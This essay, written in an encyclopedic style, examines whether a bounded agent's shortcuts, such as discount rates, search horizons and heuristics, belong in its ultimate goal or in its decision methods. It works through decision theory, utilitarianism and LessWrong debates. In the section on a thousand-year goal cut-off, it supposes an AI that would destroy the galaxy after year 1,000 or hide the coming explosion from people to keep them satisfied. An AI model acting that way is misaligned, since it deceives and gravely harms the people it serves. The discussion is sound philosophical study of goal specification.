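# Whether an agent's shortcuts for limited computation belong in its goals or in its methods

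## Goals, policies and what an agent does when it cannot compute everything

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person saving for retirement, a chess program, or a robot looking for its charging station. Every real agent is a bounded agent, with limited time, memory or processing power. It cannot work out every consequence of its possible actions, so it takes shortcuts. It stops looking ahead at some point, drops a line of action that looks bad early on, ignores outcomes that seem very unlikely, or gives the distant future less weight than the near future.

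An agent might give low weight to the distant future for either of two reasons. It may care less about the distant future, in which case the low weight is part of its goal. Or it may care just as much but be unable to predict that far ahead, in which case the low weight is a method it would give up if it could predict better. Ethics, economics and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards) each have a version of the question of which kind of agent a designer should aim for. The question is hard to state without a few terms from decision theory and from game-playing programs.

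### Wanting something and knowing how to get it

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more. When the function covers what the agent wants for its own sake, it describes the agent's ultimate goal.

An agent rarely knows for certain which outcome its act will produce, so it needs a way of ranking acts as well as outcomes. The usual one is expected utility, the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In symbols:

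EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o. P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without an umbrella has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

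If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still likes free hands best and getting wet least, but taking the umbrella now comes to 4 and leaving it comes to 4.4. The right choice is now to leave it, because the spacing between the utilities has changed. But multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every one, never alters a choice. This matters for the treatment of time, because multiplying all utilities by 0.8 never changes the choice, whereas multiplying only tomorrow's by 0.8 produces a different utility function and sometimes a different choice.

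Expected utility is a standard for judging acts, not a method for making decisions, though people often confuse the two. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, gives the example of someone walking to the shop for soap. At any moment this person could turn round, start running or hum the national anthem, and each choice might have large effects in the long run. Nobody weighs all of that, and the principle of maximising expected utility does not require it, because the principle only picks out which acts are best. It can even count against calculating, because if working out whether to turn left or right takes time or effort, one of the two turns generally has a higher expected utility than stopping to calculate.

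The theory's ideal agent can choose the best act without calculating because it already knows everything that follows from its evidence. Real agents don't. The textbook imagines an offer of £100 for giving the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most adults know. Most adults also want the £100 and are able to say the two numbers, but they couldn't work out in time which numbers to say. A bounded agent can be in this position about nearly everything it does, with a perfectly clear goal but too little time or computing power to find the act that serves it best.

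In practice, an agent has a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed. "Take the umbrella if the sky is grey" is a policy. An agent may reach its policy by careful planning, training or habit, and an observer who sees only its behaviour may be unable to tell which. The observer also cannot always tell what the agent's goal is, because agents with different ultimate goals can follow the same policy, at least for a while.

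### Looking ahead

Planning takes so much computation because the number of possible futures multiplies with each step. Each action leads to a new state of the world, which allows further actions, in a branching structure that programmers draw as a tree. With ten actions available at every step, a three-step plan means comparing a thousand paths, and a six-step plan a million. Chance adds more paths, since the same action can lead to different states. For a small world that can be in any of 100 states at each moment, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts 100^10 possible histories over ten moments, or a hundred billion billion.

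Computer scientists can shrink this by making simplifying assumptions. They can assume that each state depends only on the state just before it, which cuts the list of probabilities the agent must store to under a million. They can also assume that the value of a whole history is the sum of the values of its states, with each successive state discounted by a fixed proportion. The designer then has to specify only 100 values and the proportion. Even then, there is usually too much to compute exactly. According to the textbook, it often helps to have the agent ignore the distant future and maximise its total over the next few states.

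An agent's search horizon is the number of steps ahead it looks. A goal can also have a horizon, which is a date after which outcomes do not count. The two are easy to confuse because both are called horizons. A student who plans only as far as Friday has a short search horizon, but she has a short goal horizon only if nothing after Friday matters to her.

An agent can use an evaluation function to estimate how good a position is at the point where its search stops. A simple chess program might look a few moves ahead and then count the pieces left on each side. Having more pieces often leads to winning, though it is not the same thing, and counting pieces is quick. An agent can also save effort by pruning, which means dropping branches of the search tree before fully working them out. Pruning is separate from limiting depth, so a program that searches twenty moves deep can still miss the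 winning line if it pruned that branch at move two.

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a benefit's weight once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.8, a benefit keeps 0.8 of its weight after one step, 0.64 after two, and about a third after five. Noor (2022) gives the general form, in which the weight at delay t is δ^t and δ is the discount factor. Economists call this exponential discounting, and it is their standard model of choice over time. According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, the wider theory goes back to Paul Samuelson and Frank Ramsey in the early twentieth century, and Samuelson proposed the constant rate for simplicity.

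Mathematically, the discount rate need not be constant. In work on comparing long-run effects, the philosopher Toby Ord assigns a weight to each moment and lets the weights follow almost any pattern, provided that the total value stays finite. A goal horizon is a special case, with full weight up to some date and none after it.

An agent may give the future less weight for different reasons. An agent with pure time preference cares less about a benefit only because it comes later. An agent that uses instrumental discounting gives the future less weight in planning because it is uncertain, hard to predict or hard to influence. Both can lead to the same arithmetic, which is one reason arguments about discounting so easily repeat without being resolved.

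### Where a shortcut can sit

A designer can save computation by building a shortcut into the agent's ultimate goal. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes ordinary human cases of this. Someone who values obedience for its own sake has very little to work out, since following orders will reliably be the best option. Someone who values sticking to plans need not keep rethinking them. The textbook adds that following the plan still maximises expected utility even if the person made a mistake when forming it. This is true by the standard of the new goal, provided that sticking to the plan has enough value of its own.

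An agent can instead save computation by changing its search procedure and keeping its goal the same. It can look fewer steps ahead, prune more, or calculate less precisely. Some systems choose their own level of precision and use more computation when more is at stake. Theoretical work on which settings are best for a given machine uses the standard of bounded optimality, which means running the program that scores best on the goal among all the programs the machine can run.

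The number that guides an agent's search is harder to classify as part of the goal or part of the method. It may come from an evaluation function, or it may be a reward that a designer supplies and the agent tries to maximise. This reward need not match the designer's goal. A designer who judges a robot by its performance over a year might still reward it for its performance over an hour, if the robot learns better that way. The hourly reward is then a method for the designer, but it may be the robot's only goal.

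A fairly reliable way to tell an estimate from a goal is to ask whether it could be mistaken. If an agent estimates a position at 25 and it leads to 30, the agent has made an error and has a reason to correct it. If 25 is how much the agent values the position, there is nothing to correct. The same test applies to a pragmatic heuristic, a shortcut that an agent uses because its computation is limited. The agent should drop or loosen the shortcut when the limit eases. If it keeps the shortcut after the limit is gone, it is either making a mistake or has the shortcut in its goal.

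### Agents that choose alike for different reasons

For example, suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A gives a reward of 10 at step 1 and nothing afterwards. Option B gives nothing until step 6, when it gives 30. Both rewards are certain, and the agent cannot switch options partway through.

The first agent is short-sighted. Its goal is to maximize the total of all payments, counted equally whenever they come, but it can search only three steps ahead. It finds 10 along A and no payment in the first three steps along B, so it picks A.

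A discounting agent sees both payments, but its goal multiplies each one by 0.8 for every step after the first. Option A keeps its full value of 10. Option B comes five steps later, so it is worth 30 × 0.8^5, or about 9.83. This agent also picks A, by a narrow margin.

Both agents make the same choice, so an observer might well describe both as impatient. If each can search six steps ahead, the short-sighted agent finds the 30 and switches to B. The discounting agent already knew about the 30, so it stays with A.

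An estimating agent shows that a short search need not produce impatient behaviour in the first place. Its goal is the plain total, and it too can search only three steps ahead. But where its search stops, it applies an evaluation function, which credits the B path with 25 still to come and the A path with nothing more. It compares 10 with 25 and picks B. The estimate is wrong by 5, and this does no harm, since any figure above 10 would have led to the same choice. (The short-sighted agent has an evaluation function too, in effect. It treats everything beyond step 3 as worth zero.)

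| Agent | Values it compares now (A, B) | Choice now | Choice with a six-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted: plain total, three-step search | 10, 0 | A | B |
| Discounting: factor of 0.8, sees everything | 10, 9.83 | A | A |
| Estimating: plain total, three-step search, credits B with 25 | 10, 25 | B | B |

The short-sighted agent and the discounting agent respond differently to changes in B's payment, as well as to extra search. If the payment rises from 30 to 31, the discounting agent switches to B, because 31 × 0.8^5 is 10.16. The short-sighted agent would pass up even 31 million, because it never looks as far as step 6. If the payment stays at 30 but arrives at step 4, the discounting agent values B at 15.36 and takes it, while the short-sighted agent still misses it because its search ends at step 3.

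The factor of 0.8 is part of the goal in the example, but the same factor can also be instrumental, and the number alone does not show which it is. Suppose an agent wants the undiscounted total, but at each step after the first there is a one-in-five chance that all further payments fall through. The expected utility of B is then 0.8^5 × 30, which is again 9.83, so this agent also picks A. Without the risk, B would be worth 30 to this agent and it would switch to B, whereas an agent with the 0.8 in its goal would still pick A.

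So the agents that pick A may behave identically today but differently as soon as their circumstances change, whether through a faster processor, a safer environment or a larger prize. A designer has to decide in advance how the agent should behave after such changes. If the agent must favour the near future for now, the designer can put that preference into its ultimate goal, where it will stay, or into its methods, where the agent can revise it.

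Tim Tyler and a commenter who wrote as "Perplexed" debated this question in roughly these terms in 2010, in comment threads on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. They were partly concerned with which values to give a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. Tyler distinguished an agent's "ideal utility function", its ultimate goal, from the pragmatic one that it can actually compute. He held that discounting, or giving the future less weight, belongs only in the pragmatic one when it is due to limited resources. Perplexed also wanted to keep instrumental considerations out of the goal. They disagreed about whether any discounting would remain without those considerations, and Perplexed thought that a rational agent could discount the future as a matter of fundamental value.

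## The case for keeping the shortcuts out of the goal

Tyler first observed that an agent will usually favour the near future even if its goal counts every year equally, and he gave four reasons. The agent may die before a benefit arrives. It ages, so the same benefit is worth more to it earlier (Tyler wanted his grandmother's inheritance now, while he was young and fit enough to enjoy it). It predicts the distant future badly, and it has little influence over events that far away. Tyler spent more time thinking about tomorrow than about the same day next year, because he knew more about tomorrow and could prepare for the later day when it was closer.

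Mortality is the clearest of these. A constant chance of death works just as a discount factor does, like the one-in-five risk in the earlier example. Perplexed accepted this but doubted that other kinds of uncertainty would produce the same steady decline. Perplexed and Tyler also argued at length, mostly about chess, over whether poor foresight counts as discounting at all. But the doubt about steady decline supports Tyler's case. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, while forecasters struggle with the weather a month ahead. If these kinds of uncertainty follow different curves, a single discount factor in the goal will fit most of them badly.

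Tyler argued that all four causes depend on what the agent can do. A machine that doesn't age has one less reason to hurry, and a machine that learns to forecast better or gains more control over events has a reason to give later years more weight. So he wanted the agent to keep working out the right weight from its current circumstances. He compared discounting to the value of energy or gold. A designer could write a value for each into the goal, but an agent that needs energy will value it anyway, as a means. Fixing the value by hand makes sense only if the designer can judge the resource's usefulness better than the agent ever will, which Tyler thought unlikely with a superintelligence.

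The earlier choice between 10 at step 1 (option A) and 30 at step 6 (option B) shows how a fixed weight in the goal can distort an agent's choices. Suppose a designer knows about the one-in-five risk and writes a factor of 0.8 into the goal to cover it. If the agent also estimates the risk for itself, it discounts twice for the same risk and values B at 30 × 0.8^5 × 0.8^5, or about 3.2. It would turn B down unless B's reward were more than 93. If the risk later falls to one in a hundred, the agent still values B at only 9.35 and chooses A, because the factor of 0.8 remains in its goal.

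Tyler called the result a handicapped superintelligence. He compared it to a computer that forecasts the weather three months ahead, and an ethics graduate who wants it to look less far ahead because ordinary people do. He thought short-sightedness already does a lot of harm, for instance when governments plan only as far as the next election, and that machines could help correct it.

This argument has a gap, which Tyler partly conceded when he agreed that agents can have any utility function, including one that discounts. His list shows that a designer need not write mortality or bad forecasting into the goal. It doesn't show that no discounting should remain once those are removed, and Perplexed objected that a rate of exactly zero would be wired in too. That's true, although a zero rate cannot go out of date as 0.8 did above, since it was never an estimate. Showing that the remaining rate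 *should* be zero takes a moral argument.

### Yudkowsky's sums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and writes about the risks of advanced AI, made the moral argument in a 2008 essay, "Against Discount Rates". He objected to a discount rate in pure preferences. At 5% a year, such a rate would make it 5% more important for a poor family to have clean water in 2008 than for a similar family to have it in 2009. He thought this was discrimination, comparable to discrimination by race. He accepted what he called pseudo-discount rates, which arise from inflation, from the other investments one could have made, or from the chance that a catastrophe destroys the resources or the people who would have used them.

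The essay then compounds the 5%. Multiplying a person's weight by 0.95 for every year of delay reproduces its figures:

| Delay | Yudkowsky's number of people who together weigh less than or about as much as one person now | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 168 | 168.9 |
| 408 years | 1,226,786,652 | about 1.23 billion |
| 4,490 years | a googol (10^100) | about 1.05 × 10^100 |

At a 5% annual discount rate, saving one person from torture today is worth having 168 people tortured a century later. (An economist would more likely divide by 1.05 each year, which gives about 131 people, but the argument is the same.) The Inquisition burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno in 1600, 408 years before 2008. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who wouldn't burn 1.2 billion people in 2008 to save Bruno does not really have a 5% rate in their pure preferences.

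The Bruno example is less of a problem for a discounter than the torture example. Perplexed pointed out in a later thread that nobody can affect the past, so past events add the same amount to every option and never change a choice. A discounter could therefore give the past any weight. That reply doesn't work for the torture example, because people today can take risks that fall on people a century from now.

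A discounter might instead use a curve that flattens out, so that the distant future keeps some weight. Yudkowsky answered that any non-exponential curve leads to preference reversals. Someone in 2008 might pay a dollar to get option A in 2011 rather than option B in 2010, then pay another dollar in 2009 to switch back. One commenter thought he had overstated this, because someone who can foresee the switch in 2008 has no reason to pay the first dollar, and people with conflicting aims often bargain or make binding commitments. The earlier and later preferences still conflict, but the conflict need not cost as much money.

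Another commenter argued from interest rates that people do care 5% less about next year, since they will give up $1.05 then for $1 today. But an interest rate also reflects risk, inflation and the returns on other investments, all of which Yudkowsky had set aside at the start. Ord reports that philosophers almost uniformly set the rate of pure time preference at zero, while economists commonly use a higher rate, such as 1%. At 1%, a benefit keeps 78% of its weight after 25 years and about one part in 21,000 after a thousand years.

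Agreement among philosophers is some evidence for a zero rate, though they could all have missed the same thing. Mogensen suggests in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that they may have neglected agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting, such as a parent's reasons to put their own children first.

### The goal that stops after a thousand years

Yudkowsky also criticised a cruder shortcut. He had met would-be AI designers who couldn't get their mathematics to work for an infinite future, so they proposed cutting off the AI's planning after a thousand years. He replied that such an AI would be willing to blow up the galaxy, as long as the explosion came at least 1,001 years later.

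This is true if the cut-off is in the goal. An AI that could search only a thousand years ahead, but whose goal had no end date, would have a reason to avoid the explosion. If its search ended with the galaxy about to explode, a decent evaluation function would give that position a terrible score.

One commenter thought that even the AI with the cut-off in its goal would behave better than Yudkowsky claimed. Suppose the AI wants the world to be the way humans want it to be. Humans don't want to live in a galaxy that will explode next year. So an AI that gives no weight to anything after year 1,000 would still prevent an explosion in year 1,001, for the sake of the people alive in year 1,000.

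The reply works for the case it describes, but it offers little protection because so much depends on what exactly the AI counts. If it counts how satisfied people feel, hiding the coming explosion would serve its goal just as well as preventing it. If it counts whether people's wishes actually come true, an event in year 1,001 affects the score, so the goal doesn't really stop at year 1,000.

Suppose the AI counts how good people's lives are and cannot hide anything from them. The explosion then matters only through the distress it causes beforehand, which other benefits can outweigh. Let an ordinary year count as 1, so that the thousand years the AI considers would ordinarily total 1,000. A project would make each of those years 3% better but destroy the galaxy in year 1,001. Everyone knows what is coming, and the dread halves the value of the last fifty years. With the project, the total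 is 950 × 1.03 + 50 × 0.515 = 1,004.25, which is more than 1,000, so the AI goes ahead.

The AI would go ahead even more readily if the explosion were due in year 5,000, since people in year 1,000 would worry little about it. A cut-off that moves forward each year helps somewhat, because the AI will count year 1,001 after one year has passed. By then, though, it may have done something it can't undo.

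### An incentive to travel back in time

Yudkowsky wrote the essay after a conversation with Carl Shulman, who had a stranger argument against putting a discount rate in an AI's goal. If a benefit's weight is multiplied by 0.95 for each year it is delayed, it must also be divided by 0.95 for each year it comes earlier. Saving a life a thousand years ago would then count about 1.9 × 10^22 times as much as saving one today. An AI with this goal would prefer a one-in-10^22 chance of saving the earlier life to saving one today for certain. Shulman concluded that it would have a nearly infinite incentive to put all its resources into attempting time travel.

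This argument is weaker than the one about the thousand-year cut-off, because a designer can avoid the problem by giving every past moment the same weight as the present. Commenters also noticed that agents without a discount rate have similar trouble. One asked whether such an agent would put all its resources into escaping the universe before it runs down, since there would be so much future to gain. Another pointed out that an agent whose resources could grow exponentially would want to send them back in time whether or not its goal included a discount rate, because they would have longer to grow. The common problem seems to be tiny probabilities of enormous gains, and removing the discount rate doesn't solve it.

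### A standard and a way of deciding

Moral philosophers had already debated a version of this question about utilitarianism. According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good. Critics objected that nobody could live by this, since nobody can work out all the consequences of everything they might do.

R. Eugene Bales argued in *Act-utilitarianism* (1971) that critics of the theory had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. Many later discussions build on this paper, which also appeared in Polish as *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973). One complaint it describes is that someone who sees a person drowning and sits down to compare the benefits of helping and not helping has, in effect, chosen not to help. Another is that there are endless trivial options to consider, such as taking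 one step to the left or two.

A more theoretical objection is that the calculation can never begin. Suppose someone can do A or B. Calculating which is better is a further act, C, so they ought to consider whether to do that too. But considering whether to do A, B or C is another act, D, and so on without end. Utilitarians usually reply that people can rely on rules of thumb, such as keeping promises and helping those in trouble. Critics answer that a utilitarian must still decide each time whether to follow the rule or think the case through, which restarts the regress.

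The regress arises only if an act must result from a utilitarian calculation to be right. If utilitarianism is a standard, stopping to think is right when stopping has the best results, whether or not anyone has worked this out beforehand. Someone who jumps straight into the water can do what the standard requires without thinking about it first. The same reply can be given for an AI with a fixed goal and a limited processor, which can make its decisions in whatever way works.

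Bales defended a standard based on the actual consequences of acts. Expected utility depends on probabilities instead, so bad luck doesn't count against an agent. A limited agent can fall short of either standard, and the distinction between the standard and the procedure is useful for both.

In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) calls views that separate the two in this way "indirect utilitarianism" and names R. M. Hare and Peter Railton as the models. Hare described two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that they learned growing up. At the critical level, they work out which principles to have. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited powers of thought, who would not need the intuitive level. Tyler similarly wanted an improving machine to drop its shortcuts as it stopped needing them.

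Railton's 1984 paper, "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality", describes a husband who spends money on a trip to see his unhappy wife, although a charity could do more good with the money. He acts out of love, without calculating. Railton's ideal consequentialist can live like this too, provided that he would change his way of life if he came to think it morally indefensible. Similarly, an agent can follow a shortcut every day without thinking about the reason for it, and the shortcut remains a method as long as the agent would give it up once it stopped serving the goal.

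A drawback of separating the standard from the procedure is that a person can follow the best available procedure and still act wrongly by the standard. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes the simplest consequentialist view as one that uses the same test for both, which at least gives people consistent advice. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker thinks this conflict can be a problem for a view that tells people to decide mainly by rules but gives the rules no part in what makes acts right.

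It is awkward to tell a person who kept a promise for good reasons that keeping it led to a bad result. This is much less awkward for the designer of a machine, who needs a record of the cases in which a good procedure gave bad results in order to improve the procedure.

### Counting the reasons instead of the years

The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit applied similar reasoning to public policy in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992), which examines the usual arguments for giving less weight to effects on future people. In many of their replies, they argue that something that matters, such as uncertainty, tends to increase with distance in time but not at a constant rate, so a policymaker should account for the uncertainty directly instead of discounting by the number of years.

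Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, an earlier version of the argument, begins with harms such as deaths from escaped radiation. Suppose a container of nuclear waste has a 1% chance of leaking in its first century and a 50% chance in its tenth. An official who discounts at 1% a year because the distant future is uncertain will divide the weight of any deaths in year 900 by about 7,700, even though a leak is fifty times as likely in the tenth century as in the first. The official should instead weight the deaths only by their probability.

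Opportunity cost is a better reason for discounting, but only for some things. Money that earns 5% a year grows more than 131-fold in a century, so 76 cents invested today could pay for $100 of property damage in a hundred years. This argument works if somebody actually invests the 76 cents and money can compensate for the loss. It doesn't justify treating a death in a hundred years as less than 1% as bad as a death today.

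Cowen and Parfit also considered the argument that people may care more about their children than about their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than about later descendants. They replied that this would justify a discount based on kinship rather than time, and that the weight given to later descendants should never fall to zero, since we owe something even to strangers. They also argued that the discount wouldn't apply to every kind of effect. A government may favour its own citizens when it hands out benefits, but they thought it wrong for the United States to protect Americans by moving nuclear tests from Nevada to the South Pacific. This last reply seems weaker than the others, because someone who thinks governments may put their citizens first could well think so about harms too.

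Elsewhere Parfit made the general point by comparing time with space. Distance in space also goes along with many things that matter, but nobody concludes that we should care less about the effects of our acts by some percentage per yard.

Estimating each of these factors takes far more work than applying one rate, so a busy official may still want the rate as a shortcut. In a competition essay about a chapter by the philosopher Jacob Barrett, Kayode Adekoya suggests a way to use it safely. Barrett distinguishes moral discounting, which values future people's welfare less, from practical discounting, which accounts for things like risk and opportunity cost. Adekoya rejects moral discounting but would use a practical rate of 1–2% for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The analyst would then repeat the calculation with a rate of zero and give special consideration to any project whose ranking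 changed.

The essay gives no worked results, but the check is sensible because it identifies the cases in which the shortcut decides the outcome. Adekoya's other reason for a positive rate is more doubtful. He says that governments with short electoral cycles won't adopt a policy based on a zero rate. That may be true, but it only concerns what governments will accept, and a rate chosen for that reason would preserve the short-sightedness that Tyler complained about.

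### Leaving out the long run altogether

Some shortcuts are much more drastic than a discount rate. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, note that even mundane decisions could have large effects on the distant future, and that the people making them often have no idea what those effects will be. If such effects matter most, people may be unable to decide anything, or may need an absurd amount of effort to do so.

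One argument for keeping shortcuts out of the goal relies on the distinction between substantive rationality, which concerns what a person chooses, and procedural rationality, which concerns how the person chooses. On this view, it is often rational to use a heuristic that simplifies or even ignores information about the long run, depending on the decision. Someone may care a great deal about the people who will live in the year 3000 and still ignore them when choosing a bus route, because thinking about them wouldn't improve the choice.

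This is a strong example of a shortcut that belongs in the method, but it also shows that such shortcuts can be hard to revise, because an agent needs evidence of how well a heuristic works. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why a strategy that copes well with surprises in everyday life should also cope well over the very long term. Nobody has watched a heuristic succeed or fail over a thousand years, so an agent could keep a bad long-run heuristic for a very long time without finding out that it is bad. That is no reason to put the heuristic in the goal, where evidence would have no effect on it.

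Planners have more information to work with over shorter periods. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes a method for problems such as flood defence. Analysts test possible walls against many plausible futures, use the results to design better walls, and test again. They might look for the wall that makes flooding least likely, or the one they would least regret. The paper raises the question of whether to treat such methods as new criteria of rightness.

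*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines a related rule, robust satisficing, which favours options that do acceptably well across a wide range of futures. For planners choosing which wall to build, the rule could be a method or a goal. If it is a method, they might not need it once forecasters know which future is coming, because the planners can then build the best wall for that future. If they ultimately want a wall that is acceptable in most futures, better forecasts won't change the rule.

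### Whether an ideal that nobody can compute is any use

All of this assumes that it makes sense to hold a limited agent to a goal it can't fully work out, which some philosophers doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* discusses a parallel case in the theory of knowledge, the demand that all of a person's beliefs be consistent. A hundred independent beliefs can be true or false in 2^100 combinations, and a computer that checked a trillion of them a second would take about 40 billion years to finish. Some epistemologists conclude that complete consistency isn't an appropriate standard for human beings, on the principle that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do.

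The principle is plausible as a rule about blame, since it would be unfair to criticise someone for failing to do 40 billion years of checking. But a standard is also useful for comparing estimates. In the earlier example, the estimating agent's figure of 25 for option B was better than the short-sighted agent's zero only because there was a true figure, 30, to compare them with. If the goal were only whatever each agent could compute, neither estimate would be better than the other.

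An ideal can also guide design in practice, because designers can often compute it for small cases. Programmers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces on the board. They can test an evaluation function on those positions, see how often it leads to a losing move, and correct it before using it on positions with 32 pieces, where nobody knows the right answer. The test is imperfect, since a function that does well in endings may do badly in openings, but without the ideal the programmers would have nothing to test against.

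Bounded optimality answers more of the objection because it never requires more than the machine can do, yet it still scores programs by the original goal. A designer can therefore allow for a machine's limits without writing them into its goal.

The reply depends on the ideal having a definite value that an estimate can be close to. Perplexed thought the reply fails on this point. If an agent cares equally about every year of an endless future, the total value may be infinite whatever the agent does, and no estimate can be close to an infinite total.

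## The case for discounting in the goal itself

Perplexed agreed with Tyler that mortality, bad forecasts and slow processors don't belong in an agent's goal. But Perplexed thought an agent could still prefer earlier benefits with those factors left out, and that this preference would be no more a shortcut than preferring tea to coffee.

Perplexed argued first that people may really have such a preference, and that consistency does not rule it out. Perplexed also argued that the infinite totals made some discounting unavoidable.

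### Caring less about later

Yudkowsky's example of two poor families, one that gets clean water in 2008 and another in 2009, can test for this preference. One commenter stipulated that both families will survive, a bad year does no lasting harm, an early start brings no extra benefits, and the chance to help will not come again. On those terms, the commenter didn't mind which family got the water. Perplexed moved the dates to 2012 and 2013, valued the earlier water a few per cent more, and saw no moral error in that.

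Perplexed also gave the reason that someone deciding in 2007 will have another year to help the 2009 family. As Tyler noticed, this is an instrumental reason, and the commenter's conditions exclude it. Perplexed's considered view was that the preference needs no further reason. People may have evolved this preference because their ancestors often died young, but that doesn't make it instrumental for the people who have it now. Parents love their children for their own sake, even though evolution produced that love because it helped genes spread.

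In principle, an observer could measure a preference for earlier benefits. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of surviving each year and also multiplies a benefit by 0.9 for each year of delay, just because it comes later. Its overall discount factor is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If its chance of survival rises to 99%, the factor rises to 0.891, not 0.99. Tyler accepted a test of this kind. An observer who knows an agent's risks can work out how much it should discount because of them, and any further discounting belongs to its goal.

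Perplexed wanted an AI to learn discounting from humans, as part of working out its values by studying what they want, rather than be given a fixed rate. Perplexed added that the rate might change as human lifespans changed. But this suggests that some human discounting is a response to mortality, and an AI that copied that part would be copying a shortcut. The AI would have to remove that part first, and nobody knows how much discounting would remain.

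The economist Robin Hanson also disagreed with Yudkowsky, in a reply that Perplexed recommended, and Perplexed thought most economists did too. Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* describes why economists generally leave such preferences alone. On the usual view, a high discount rate is a person's own business, and preferences are open to criticism only when they conflict with each other. This is a good reply to anyone who calls discounters irrational. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, who thought discounting was unfair to other people, because consistent preferences can still be unfair, as a racist's may be.

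### What consistency requires

Perplexed put the disagreement into two formulas. Let V(s, t) be the value that someone at time s places on a human life at time t.

Strong invariance: V(t, t + 1) = V(t, t + 101)

Weak invariance: V(t, t + 1) = V(t + 100, t + 101)

Under the strong principle, someone in 2010 must value a life in 2011 and a life in 2111 equally. Under the weak principle, someone in 2110 must value a life in 2111 as much as someone in 2010 values a life in 2011. Perplexed accepted only the weak principle, and argued that this time-invariance requires exponential discounting but not a rate of zero.

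This is nearly right, but the weak principle also allows other curves. One is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a benefit d days away by 1 + κd, where κ sets how steep the curve is. If a person's κ is 1, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or 3.23, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, which is worth only 55, and the person takes the $100. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that many people have such preferences. The person never breaks the weak principle, because a benefit one day away is always worth half as much as the same benefit today.

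The missing condition is that the agent sticks to its plans as time passes. Perplexed probably took this for granted, having conceded elsewhere that non-exponential discounting risks inconsistency. Let D(k) be the weight of a benefit k steps away, which by the weak principle depends only on k. The agent compares benefits k and k + 1 steps away using the ratio D(k + 1)/D(k). After k steps, the same two benefits are zero steps and one step away, and the ratio is D(1)/D(0). For the agent never to change its mind, the two ratios must be equal. Each extra step therefore multiplies the weight by the same number γ, and D(k) = γ^k.

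This argument does not fix γ, which could be 0.95, 0.5, 1 (no discounting) or even 1.05 (more weight on later benefits). *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* identifies a stricter condition that would make the discount rate zero (γ = 1). Under this condition, the time between two outcomes must never affect the choice between them, so a buyer who prefers red cars to blue ones must prefer a red car in a hundred years to a blue car today. The paper's author suspects that no one can reach a zero rate without criticising individual preferences, which economists generally refuse to do.

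So Perplexed was right that Yudkowsky needs a moral premise as well as consistency. But the argument doesn't support any particular positive discount rate either, and Perplexed admitted giving no reason for one.

### Agents that change their plans

Lattimore and Hutter drop the weak principle and let an agent's weights depend on its age as well. They prove that an agent will stick to its plans in every environment if and only if its weights for the dates still to come always keep the same proportions to each other. An agent that counts everything equally up to the year 2100 and nothing afterwards meets this condition, but one that always counts only the next two steps does not.

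The second kind of agent can do extremely badly. Suppose an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows from 1/2 at step 1 to 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one prefers 2/3 at step 2 to 1/2 now, so it waits. At step 2 it prefers to wait for 3/4 at step 3, and the same happens at every later step, so it waits forever and gets nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards at the first four steps are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, so an agent with this factor plans to collect at step 3 and carries out that plan.

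Many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth, so they have a milder form of the two-step agent's problem. According to Lattimore and Hutter, this seems to cause little trouble in practice, presumably because few games reward endless waiting. They also show that small departures from consistent weights, such as rounding errors, do an agent little harm.

Callender doubts that reason requires either sticking to plans or the weak principle. Sticking to a plan makes sense if a person's tastes and circumstances stay the same, but over ten years they seldom do. Someone who bought a bright orange car because they had wanted one ten years earlier would seem odd. Economists often warn that others can exploit a person whose preferences reverse, but the exploiter would have to know when the reversal will come and at what prices.

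Most experiments also fail to show that people reverse their preferences, because they question each person only once. Someone may prefer $100 today to $120 next week, and also prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. That person has changed their mind only if they take the $100 when the year is up. Callender cites a study in rural Nigeria by Janssens, Kramer and Swart, who questioned people twice. They found that 43.4% changed their preferences, but even more broke the weak principle. Some of those who changed had lost income unexpectedly, which is a good reason to want money sooner.

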